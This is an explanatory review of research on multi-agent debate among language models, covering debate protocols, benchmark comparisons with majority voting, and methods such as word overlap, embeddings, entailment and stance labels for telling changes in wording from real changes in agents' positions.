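# Do agents in multi-agent debate hold different positions or only use different words, and how can the difference be measured?

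## What is multi-agent debate, and what counts as a different position?

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting one answer from several language models, or several copies of the same model. Each participant, called an agent, answers a question alone, then reads what the others wrote and answers again. The transcripts contain many objections, concessions and qualifications, but these may not reflect changes in the agents' views. An agent can object at length to a message whose conclusion it shares, or drop its own answer without objecting to anything.

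### The standard protocol

The usual form of the method comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. With the voting rule that later work made standard, it runs like this:

1. Every agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning. No agent sees another's work yet.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. One of the 2023 prompts offers the others' solutions "as additional information".
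3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A rule turns the last answers into one output. This is usually a majority vote, though some systems have a further model write a synthesis.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. In one of their two-agent examples, the agents must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 calculates 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595 gems, and keeps that answer throughout. Agent 1 sets up the wrong equation and answers 225. After reading Agent 2's solution, it adopts the correct count of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. One round later, it answers 595 and says it agrees with Agent 2. Its last message contains no calculation, so the transcript does not show whether it redid the sum or copied the total.

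Debate was meant to work like checking an exam answer by a second method, where a disagreement prompts a closer look at both lines of work. Du and colleagues claimed that it does more than pick out the most common answer. They reported cases in which every agent started out wrong but the group still reached the right answer, which no vote over the first answers could achieve. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On 100 school maths problems, the vote scored 81% and debate 85%, but each of these two figures is uncertain by nearly four points, so the gap is weak evidence that debate beats voting.

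Later tests cast doubt on this expectation. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a majority vote over five agents' first answers, before any exchange, with the vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. Averaged over seven benchmarks, voting alone scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 73.8% for the best debate variant. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and draws its answer at random according to those weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer. They prove that an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. But the agents in this model only count answers and never read arguments, so the proof cannot show that arguments are worthless, and support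 for that claim has to come from the benchmark results.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three agents on CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice common-sense questions. All ten groups scored 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points lower after debate than with a vote on their first answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a test of 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine independent samples. All three studies relied mostly on small models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the strongest current ones.

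Accuracy measures only the panel's output. Two panels can have the same accuracy even if no agent in one changed its answer and every agent in the other did, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

### Debate for a judge

The word "debate" also refers to a different design, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

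These debaters are not expected to learn from each other. Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the first then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If the first agent had replied "Wait, no...Hawaii!" instead, it should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They acknowledge that this is unnatural by the standards of human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. Their rules also let both agents open with the same answer, so even competing agents need not differ in their conclusions.

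In this design, the debate is meant to inform the judge's decision, and the change of mind that matters is the judge's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the arguments as information that may help a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave two copies of one model opposite statements to defend. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% after, but this result doesn't show what the debaters would have answered on their own. Even with opposite statements to defend, the experimenters feared that the debaters might converge and express "the same content with different wording", so they required each one to keep to one coherent line of argument.

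### Four outputs and one exchange

The rest of the problem concerns debate among peers, where the type of question matters. If a question has a right answer, an observer can score each change of answer as a repair or as damage. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) instead uses 50 opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from cross-national surveys. An opinion question here is one with no unique correct answer, which is different from a question that calls for free text. A translation is free text, for example, but some translations are better than others.

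On an opinion question, keeping a position isn't necessarily better than changing it, so an experimenter can simply measure whether an agent's position changed. But using opinion questions removes one of the clearest reasons an agent could have for changing its answer, which is that a peer has found an error in its working.

On every turn of Qian's debates an agent writes four things in a single pass:

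- a reply to one message from a peer;
- a label for how far it agrees with that message, from "strongly agree" through "leaning agree" and "leaning disagree" to "strongly disagree";
- its choice among the survey options, which is its conclusion;
- a paragraph setting out its own view of the survey question and its reasons.

An agent's position is its conclusion and the reasons for it. Its reply and label are about another agent's message. Other agents see only the reply, and the rest of the agent's output goes into the experimenter's log.

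Two agents can choose the same answer for very different reasons. In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra, from OpenAI, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines, debated the survey statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Both began by choosing "completely disagree". Inkling argued that university matters equally regardless of gender, that education is a fundamental human right, and that devaluing education for girls wastes talent. Terra argued that the value of university depends on a person's abilities and goals, and that vocational training suits some people better.

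Both agents then replied under an instruction to stress-test every position. Terra called Inkling's central claim persuasive, considered the best case for the opposite view and rejected it. It also criticized two of Inkling's reasons, writing that university is not equally important to every individual and that calling university education a fundamental right overstates the case. Terra labelled this reply "strongly agree" despite these criticisms. Under Qian's rubric, the label describes agreement with the peer's central position and allows minor reservations.

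Inkling accepted both corrections but warned that talk of other paths can become a way to steer girls out of academia. It labelled its reply "leaning agree" and kept its stance at "completely disagree". It ended the reply by claiming that its original stance was "fortified rather than weakened". Yet in the position paragraph it wrote in the same pass, Inkling conceded the point about rights and granted that university is not the only valid path. The reply alone is therefore a poor guide to what changed.

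It is hard to judge how much Inkling conceded. In its first paragraph, Inkling had called education in general a fundamental right, not university education. Terra objected to a claim that Inkling had not quite made, and Inkling then withdrew it. Qian's rubric for comparing two position texts has a grade called "adjusted" for cases where the reasons, scope or qualifications change but the conclusion stays the same, and this exchange probably belongs there. But the study's reported rates count only changed options and changed main conclusions, so they would not count this exchange as a change.

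Each of the four outputs can therefore change while the others stay roughly the same. Terra's reply was full of objections, and its own position barely changed afterwards. Inkling kept its conclusion but changed its reasons. The labels are also imprecise. Each agent endorsed the other's main claim with reservations, yet one wrote "strongly agree" and the other "leaning agree". Across the whole study, the tone instruction changed these labels a lot, while the agents' answers rarely changed.

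In another of Qian's debates, by contrast, an agent changed its conclusion but kept much the same reasons. The question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, and Terra began with "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that people would ordinarily take the question to be about gay people and their relationships, so Terra's option could sound like an evasion. Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Both before and after the switch, it held that an orientation as such needs no moral approval and that same-sex relationships are subject to the same standards as any others, such as consent and honesty. It had mainly changed how it read the survey question, but a count of changed options would record a complete reversal.

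### Divergence and revision

Divergence is a difference between the positions of two or more agents at the same moment, and revision is a difference between one agent's earlier and later positions. If $y_{i,t}$ is the option that agent $i$ chooses in round $t$, the conclusions of agents 1 and 2 diverge when $y_{1,t} \neq y_{2,t}$. Agent 1 has revised its conclusion when $y_{1,t} \neq y_{1,t-1}$, and this kind of revision is called a flip. Agents can also diverge in their reasons or revise them, but no simple formula detects this.

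The debating system in *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) depends on tracking both. It has two agents on different models debate and checks for two patterns that suggest further talk is useless. If either pattern occurs twice in a row, the system ends the pair's debate and brings in more agents to vote. The first two rows below show those patterns, with A and B as the possible answers. The other two rows are added for comparison.

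| The two agents' answers, round by round | Divergence | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| AB → AB → AB ("persistent deadlock") | every round | none |
| AB → BA → AB ("answer exchange") | every round | both agents, every round |
| AB → BB → BB | first round only | one agent, once |
| AA → BB → BB | none | both agents, once |

In a deadlock, the two agents disagree as much as possible and never revise their answers. In the last row, by contrast, the agents agree in every round, although both have abandoned their first answer. Answer exchange is the easiest pattern to misread. Every round has one vote for A and one for B, so a log of vote totals alone would make it look as if neither agent had changed its answer, when both keep switching. Detecting the switches requires a record of each agent's answer in every round.

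The result also depends on which part of the position the experimenter compares. In the university exchange, the two agents agreed on the conclusion throughout. Their reasons differed at first because Terra had allowed for vocational routes and Inkling had not mentioned them. This difference narrowed when Inkling adopted Terra's point.

Because language models generate text with some randomness, some divergence may occur without any lasting difference between the agents, and some revision without any influence from the debate. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two agents with identical weights, 70% on A and 30% on B, will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A single agent that answers twice with those weights, without seeing a peer's answer, will change its answer just as often.

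These measurements cannot establish whether an agent believes what it says. Qian treats the agreement label, the reply and the agent's own answer as separately measured outcomes, and states that none of them alone establishes an underlying belief or the reasoning that produced the answer. In the classical mathematical models of opinion that Qian cites, the opinion an agent communicates is by definition the opinion it holds, but this is not guaranteed for language models.

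A difference between agents' positions counts as genuine only if it can be measured. Agents hold different positions when they choose different options on the original question, or when they give substantively different reasons for the same option, regardless of tone. Likewise, an agent has revised its position when its stated answer or reasons differ from those it gave before. These differences may be shallow, because they may come from a prompt's wording or from chance, and may disappear when someone repeats the question. Researchers can test how stable a difference is by asking repeatedly, and they don't first need to settle whether a language model has beliefs.

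## How can a difference in wording be told from a difference in position?

When agents choose from fixed options, a program can compare their conclusions directly. Reasons come as free text, though, and so do many conclusions, so someone has to compare the texts. Three statements about a tax show why this is difficult:

- A: "The tax should be raised."
- B: "Raising the tax is the right course."
- C: "The tax should not be raised."

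A and B express the same position in different words. C expresses the opposite position, although it differs from A by only one word. A good measure should group A with B and separate C from both.

### Word overlap

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. A and C are opposites but score highest of any pair, at 5/6, or 0.83, because C contains all five words of A plus "not". A and B share only "the" and "tax" out of nine distinct words, so they score 2/9, or 0.22.

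Cleaning up the text doesn't solve the problem. If "raised" and "raising" count as the same word, the score for A and B rises to 0.38, still far below the score for A and C. Programmers often delete common words before comparing texts, but many standard lists of these words include "not", and deleting it makes A and C identical.

The tax example is typical of how people write opposites, because negating a sentence usually means adding a word or two and keeping the rest, whereas restating it means replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared short instructions with altered versions and found that reversed instructions had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewrites had about 0.06.

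*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) bases its measure of "argument diversity" on word overlap, with a higher value meaning less overlap. A and B would therefore count as a more diverse pair than A and C. The study also counts a peer reference whenever an agent names another agent alongside "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". This count shows how often agents take up each other's messages, but not whether they agree, because "I agree with Agent B" and "I disagree with Agent B" add equally to the total. The study's measure of consensus is more reliable because it doesn't compare texts. The agents forecast a number, and the study calculates how much the variance of those forecasts falls between the first round and the last.

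Word overlap is still useful for finding copied text. If an agent's new message shares most of its words with a message it has just read, the agent may have copied the wording along with the answer.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Paraphrases can score high even if they share few words with the original. But the score also depends heavily on topic, and A and C have the same topic.

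Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, report that sentence-embedding models group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of this problem to how the field defines similarity. On a common scale from 0 to 1, two texts that are not equivalent but share a topic score 0.2, and the definition leaves out negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, identical except that one adds "very well", had a cosine similarity of 0.96. When one of them was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98.

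Frias tested the problem on a working system that raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. The system raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Weakening an instruction was an even worse case than negating it. In the first set of texts, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. This matters for debate because an agent may revise its position by softening it.

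Embeddings do contain some information about position. Frias also built a set of pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap with the original. On these, the two best of nine embedding set-ups scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. But the best cut-off between "same" and "different" depended on the word overlap, which nobody controls in a real debate. The test was also small, with ten pairs per condition, one annotator and texts generated by one model.

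Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show mathematically how a shared topic can drown out a disagreement. Suppose that an embedding $\mathbf{e}$ consists of a part $\mathbf{c}$ for the thing of interest, here the stance, and a part $\mathbf{z}$ for everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine similarity of two texts is then

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2)=\frac{\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{z}_2}{\|\mathbf{e}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_2\|}.$$

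Two texts with exactly opposite stances can still have a very high similarity score. If everything else in them is the same, and the shared part $\mathbf{z}$ is four times as long as the stance part $\mathbf{c}$, their similarity is (16 − 1)/(16 + 1), or 0.88. The factor of four is only for illustration, and real embeddings don't separate this neatly.

One remedy Li and colleagues propose is to rewrite each text to keep the topic but remove the stance, score this neutral version too, and subtract its score from the original's. For statement A, the neutral version might be "This is about whether to raise the tax."

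In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) uses a language model to extract each opinion as a self-contained sentence before embedding it, because phrases such as "I agree with your point" would distort a comparison between a group discussion and a set of separate answers. Human annotators checked 398 extracted opinions and accepted 98.2% of them. But the extraction also removes hedging, and an agent that hedges may hold a different position from one that doesn't.

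Yao repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and got similar rankings of the experimental conditions, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. The rankings therefore don't depend much on the choice of embedding model, but all three models could share the same weakness on negation. In a blind comparison of 42 pairs of responses, human annotators leaned the same way as the embedding measure, though the difference was not statistically significant.

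For debate research, the most useful part of Yao's design is its baseline. Yao randomly split the opinions from a single condition into halves and found that about 30% of the opinion clusters in one half had no close match in the other. When two groups of agents are compared this way, the share of unmatched clusters therefore has to exceed about 30% before it suggests any difference between the groups.

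### Did agents really reach agreement above 0.88?

*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) reports no baseline of this kind. It concludes that debating agents tend strongly to seek consensus, and that they reach "high semantic agreement" of more than 0.88 without being told to agree.

The debates covered 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Both debaters ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. One was given the persona of an evidence-driven analyst and the incentive "truth", and the other the persona of a values-focused ethicist and the incentive "persuasion". A third agent moderated. Reza embedded the two debaters' final stances and calculated their cosine similarity, which averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

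The score of 0.88 is hard to interpret because Reza does not name the embedding model or report how two opposite stances on one of these topics would score. The sentences about research grants contradicted each other and still scored 0.98, though another embedding model might have separated them better. The two debaters also ran on the same model, and a shared writing style could have raised the 0.88.

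Most of the scale seems to go unused in Reza's own case studies. In all three debates, the agents already scored between 0.715 and 0.859 at the end of the first round. Reza presents one of them, about whether film critics judge films by ideology, as a case of polarization, though its score went from 0.793 to 0.726 and then back up to 0.770. Reza therefore treats 0.77 as a breakdown in consensus and 0.88 as a powerful tendency towards it. These scores differ by only 0.11, and the scores in the three-round debates had a standard deviation of 0.081.

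Reza also found that the scores varied no more on contentious topics than on others, and took this as a sign that the tendency is robust. But the test compared the spread of the scores, not their average. Scores that mostly reflected a shared topic would also be much the same on contentious and uncontentious topics.

A shared topic can't fully explain high scores, though. In another experiment, Reza set two "contrarian" agents against each other for five rounds, and many of those debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 even though both agents were discussing the same topic. The contrarian agents ran on a different model, gpt-oss-20B, which may write its final stances differently, so the comparison isn't clean. Better evidence comes from a debate about abolishing the US airport security agency, where the score rose from 0.715 to 0.952 to 1.000. The topic stayed the same, so something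 else must have changed. A score of 1.000 suggests that the final texts were nearly identical, which could be agreement or copying.

The study uses the same kind of measure for revision, with the same weakness. The largest change it recorded, a cosine distance of 0.596, came in a debate that started from a racist claim about Detroit. Reza interprets this as the agents correcting a biased premise, which is plausible. But Li and colleagues point out that a change of vocabulary can also produce a large distance, and agents that drop offensive language will change their vocabulary whatever they conclude.

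Reza's result therefore shows that the agents' final texts were similar, but it does not establish that the agents agreed, because their shared topic could account for much of the score. Reza has released the code and results, so someone could check the claim by labelling each final stance as for or against the proposition, then comparing the scores of pairs that agree with those of pairs that don't.

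Embeddings are more informative when each agent's conclusion is recorded separately. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), on content moderation, compares the written reasoning of several agents that have each judged the same item. If their reasoning is similar but their verdicts differ, the paper interprets this as the agents considering the same things but applying them differently. It presents this as a claim about the text, not about any hidden reasoning. But texts about the same post will be somewhat similar whatever the agents consider, so this interpretation also needs a baseline.

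### Entailment and semantic entropy

One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Natural language inference (NLI) models label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The order of the pair matters, because "The tax should be raised by 5%" entails "The tax should be raised", but not the other way round. If two statements entail each other, they mean roughly the same thing.

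Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a method on this idea. They wanted to find questions on which a model makes up an answer, so that it says one thing on one attempt and something else on the next. The method works as follows:

1. Ask one model the same question several times. They used ten answers.
2. Take the answers one by one and check whether each entails, and is entailed by, the first member of an existing group, given the question. If so, add it to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
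3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, $H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$.

For the tax statements, A and B form one group because each entails the other. C contradicts A, so it forms a second group. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an entropy of 0.64 nats (using natural logarithms). If each distinct wording had formed its own group, the entropy would have been 1.10 nats. If the entailment labels are right, the method distinguishes a difference in wording from a difference in position in this example, which word overlap failed to do.

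This calculation, which Farquhar and colleagues call the discrete version, counts answers. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that these probabilities can change a lot when the model changes slightly. A debate study can avoid this objection by counting each agent once.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues' measure, which groups answers by meaning, ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. But they grouped only answers from the same model and advised care when comparing very different models. *Propaganda AI* (2025) applied entailment grouping across models, and a manual inspection found no systematic tendency to group contradictory answers together or to split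 equivalent ones.

The method suits sentences that make a single claim, but an agent's position in a debate may be a paragraph containing six, and two such positions will rarely entail each other in full. Each agent would then form its own group, and the entropy would be at its maximum even if the panel agreed about nearly everything. The method can also divide short answers too finely. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service. For biographies, they broke each text into separate factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the answers to those questions. A debate study could do the same with an agent's reasons.

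The grouping also treats contradictory and neutral pairs alike, since neither is a match. This makes little difference for spotting uncertainty, but in a debate it matters a lot whether Agent 2 has denied Agent 1's claim or only added a detail, so the original labels are worth keeping.

#### How accurate is the grouping?

Later studies have checked the grouping step, and their results have varied widely. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person sorted 100 model answers to each question by meaning. Where the answers differed in meaning, a prompted language model (GPT-4o-mini) matched the person's decision on 84% of pairs, and a dedicated natural language inference (NLI) model matched it on 85%. Grouping by embeddings reached 82%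 with a well-chosen cut-off and 66% with a poor one.

On that evidence, embeddings and entailment perform almost equally well. But answers such as "Africa" and "Asia" share a topic and use different content words, whereas "raise the tax" and "don't raise the tax" use nearly the same ones. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) entirely replaces the entailment step with embedding groups, which could bring back the confusion between A and C in a debate about opinions.

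*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 inspected merges by an entailment model were clearly wrong. Replacing exact matching with entailment also made the agreement-based methods in that study 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points worse at detecting errors on two question sets.

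Frias's results are the most worrying. On one set of texts, an NLI model scored 0.83 at telling faithful rewrites from altered instructions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a second set, written separately, it scored 0.53, though the uncertainty is large (0.36 to 0.71) because the set had only 40 texts.

The type of text probably explains much of the gap. Changing "must" to "should" in an instruction is a less obvious difference than naming the wrong river in a trivia answer. Debating agents often repeat each other's sentences with a qualification added, so their replies are more like Frias's instructions than trivia answers. But these tests of the grouping relied mostly on small NLI models or on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger current model may do better.

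#### How many answers are enough?

McCabe and colleagues also found that the discrete version of semantic entropy comes out too low with ten answers, because a small sample misses the rarer meanings. The same problem affects a debate when a researcher uses a panel of three agents to estimate how such agents tend to split, since three is a very small sample. It doesn't arise when the researcher only wants to know how that panel split in a given round, because the three agents are then the whole group.

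Suppose three agents each answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a distribution with an entropy of 0.61 nats. All three will give the same answer by chance in 37% of debates, and the measured entropy in those debates will be zero. The average measured entropy over many debates would be about 0.40 nats. A single unanimous round is therefore weak evidence that the agents have no tendency to disagree.

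### Stance labels and what they leave out

Stance detection classifies a text's attitude towards a particular target. *TATA* (2023) explains that this is hard to automate because what counts as support depends on the topic, so a detector trained on some topics may work poorly on others. The target must also be clear. In a debate, "I disagree" may refer to the original question, a peer's conclusion or one of the peer's reasons, and a detector that confuses these will measure the use of challenging language instead of the agent's position.

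Once every agent has a stance label on the original question, stance entropy describes how divided the panel is. If $p_{k,t}$ is the share of agents that take stance $k$ in round $t$, and there are $K$ possible stances, then

$$H_t=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{k,t}\ln p_{k,t}.$$

The result is zero when all agents take the same stance and $\ln K$ when they are evenly split across every stance. Dividing by $\ln K$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but here the researcher fixes the categories in advance instead of deriving them from the answers. For A, B and C, both measures give 0.64.

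Stance entropy leaves out several things. With three agents and two stances, it can only be 0 or 0.64, so it indicates only whether the panel was unanimous. It also does not measure how far apart the stances are. On a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", two agents one step apart have the same entropy as two agents at opposite ends. Like a vote total, it also stays the same when two agents swap stances.

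The entailment label also discards information. The table compares five statements with A, "The tax should be raised". The entailment column is based on a strict reading of the sentences, not on a model's output.

| Statement | Word overlap with A | Entailment with A | Yes/no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the tax is the right course. | 0.22 | both ways | yes |
| The tax should not be raised. | 0.83 | contradiction | no |
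| The tax should be raised if wages recover. | 0.63 | one way | yes |
| The tax should be raised slightly. | 0.83 | one way | yes |
| The tax should be raised because it deters smoking. | 0.56 | one way | yes |

Labelling the six statements, including A, as yes or no splits them five to one, with an entropy of 0.45 nats. Grouping statements only when each entails the other gives five groups and an entropy of 1.56 nats. The yes/no labels leave out a condition, a limit on degree and a reason. The grouping reflects these differences, but it counts "raise it slightly" as just as distinct from A as "don't raise it".

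These details can decide what an agent would do next. If wages fall, an agent that made its support conditional on a recovery has no reason to vote for the tax, while an agent that only wants to deter smoking can still support it. A practical solution is to record each position's direction, conditions, degree and main reasons separately.

Some studies already measure stance by degree. *Belief Engine* (2026) gives each agent's stance a number and measures how far a supporter and an opponent move towards each other. On whether social media does more harm than good, the distance between them shrank by 1.26 on average when both agents were set to be "open" and by 0.33 when both were "stubborn". On whether homeopathy does more harm than good, the figures were 0.52 and 0.10. A yes/no label would show these movements only when an agent crossed from one side to the other.

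To compare reasons, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) again uses Jaccard similarity, but applies it to the set of values behind each explanation instead of the words. The values overlapped more when models agreed on a moral verdict than when they disagreed. The overlap grew as models moved from disagreement to consensus, and grew less when they did not reach consensus. Comparing values avoids the problem that "not" causes for word overlap, as long as the values are identified correctly.

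### Ratings by a blind judge

A person or a language model can also act as a judge, reading both texts and rating how much they agree. In principle, a judge can consider negation, conditions and degree together, and can tell an objection to a side point from a rejection of the main claim. But what the judge knows about the speaker can bias the rating. For example, a judge that knows an agent was told to be critical may find more criticism in the agent's reply.

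Qian's study therefore withholds the agent's own agreement label and tone instruction from the judge, a language model that receives the survey question, the options, the peer's message and the reply. Its prompt includes instructions to identify the peer's central position first and to ignore politeness, assigned roles and the apparent identity of the models. The rating, like the agent's own label, measures agreement with the peer's message, so even a perfect judge would not detect every change of position.

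The tone of a reply can still affect a judge's rating when the label is hidden, even if the judge is told to ignore politeness. A researcher can test for this by having the judge rate a polite and a blunt version of a reply with the same content. If the ratings differ, tone is affecting them.

Length needs a similar check. In the audits that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites, the most common mistake was splitting wordy refusals that amounted to the same answer into separate groups. A judge of debates could make the same mistake with two long paragraphs that reach the same conclusion through different reasoning. Adding neutral sentences to a reply would show whether length alone changes the judge's rating.

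A judge may also rate a debater's agreement or objections differently when both run on models from the same developer, because it finds that debater's phrasing more natural. Removing the debaters' names does not prevent this, since the style remains. One check is to have judges from at least two developers rate every exchange and see whether the judges' disagreements depend on which model wrote the reply.

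A judge's ratings may also vary from one run to the next. *CortexDebate* (2025) uses text similarity inside a debate system, and it compared estimating that similarity with embeddings and with a prompted language model (DeepSeek R1). The system's scores varied more across three runs with the language model. A single rating from a judge is therefore noisy, and repeated ratings are needed to measure the noise.

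Frias recommends testing any of these measures on pairs of texts that share their wording but reach opposite decisions, and on pairs that reach the same decision in different words. The four software test suites Frias examined contained no pairs of the first kind. Someone other than the measure's designer should write the pairs. Frias built a correction for word overlap that scored 0.75 on Frias's own set of altered instructions but only 0.53 on a set written in a separate session without access to Frias's texts or code. Frias had predicted that it would pass this second test. Confusing wording with meaning also produced two of the study's headline findings, both later withdrawn, even though Frias was looking for that error.

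## Do different models, personas or assigned sides give agents different positions?

Researchers can apply these measures to agents' first answers, before any agent has read a peer's message. Any differences at that point come from chance or from how the designer set up the panel. Designers can sample one model several times, mix models, give agents personas or assign them sides to defend. All of these change the text, but some change the agents' positions much more than others.

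### Copies of one model

The simplest panel consists of copies of one model, which give different answers only because a model picks its words partly at random. How often the copies disagree depends on how evenly the model's answers are split. In the earlier example, two copies with a 70–30 split between two answers disagreed almost half the time, but with a 95–5 split they would disagree less than 10% of the time. The differences also aren't stable, since the copies may swap answers on the next run.

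In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers to open-ended requests vary by sampling 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that pairs of answers to different requests make a poor comparison because they don't share a topic. They instead examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much of the high similarity comes from answering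 the same request. Jiang and colleagues describe their random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Yao found that raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on the spread of opinions. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives also had almost no effect.

### Different models

Mixing models from different developers ought to bring in more variety, because their training differs. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested this against human writers. Their main source was Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which several invited contributors answered the same question in short essays. They used 1,039 of these essays from 195 debates, along with 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax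 families, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions under three conditions:

- In the "vanilla" condition, the model saw only the question and wrote each essay in a separate call.
- In the "diversified" condition, the model wrote a set of essays in one call, with instructions to vary the claims, reasons and structure as widely as possible.
- In the "position-guided" condition, the model received one human contributor's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and wrote from that person's perspective.

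A Gemini model extracted the main argument of each essay and rated how much each pair of arguments from the same debate overlapped. An argument counts as unique if no other argument in its group is equivalent to it or overlaps strongly with it. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time on whether the arguments overlapped substantially.

Larger groups offer more chances for a match, so the study compares groups at a common sample size $m$. If a group has $n$ arguments, and $d_i$ of the others match argument $i$, the unique rate is

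$$U_m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}.$$

The fraction inside the sum is the chance that argument $i$ has no match in a random sample of $m$ arguments that includes it. For example, with nine writers and a sample of five, an argument that matches one other has a 50% chance of counting as unique, because the sample includes four of the other eight arguments.

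In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the vanilla ones. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. In one debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

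The gap is large, but the comparison favours the humans in two ways. The vanilla figure uses one representative argument per model, which leaves out any variation between a model's own essays. The newspaper also chose its contributors, and its editors probably wanted a range of views, so a random group of people might repeat each other more. The models may also have memorized the debates, since Room for Debate ended in 2018 and could be in their training data. But there was also a large gap in six recent *Boston Review* forums, where 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of vanilla ones were unique. Most of these forums were too new for three of the five models to have trained on.

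The unique rate also doesn't show whether the models reached the same conclusion, because two essays can support the same side with different main arguments. On the 97 questions with two clear sides, vanilla essays supported the proposition 56.1% of the time and opposed it 34.5% of the time. These totals pool all the debates, so they don't show how often two models took opposite sides on the same question. The models' essays took a strong stance less often than the human essays did (63.4% compared with 76.1%).

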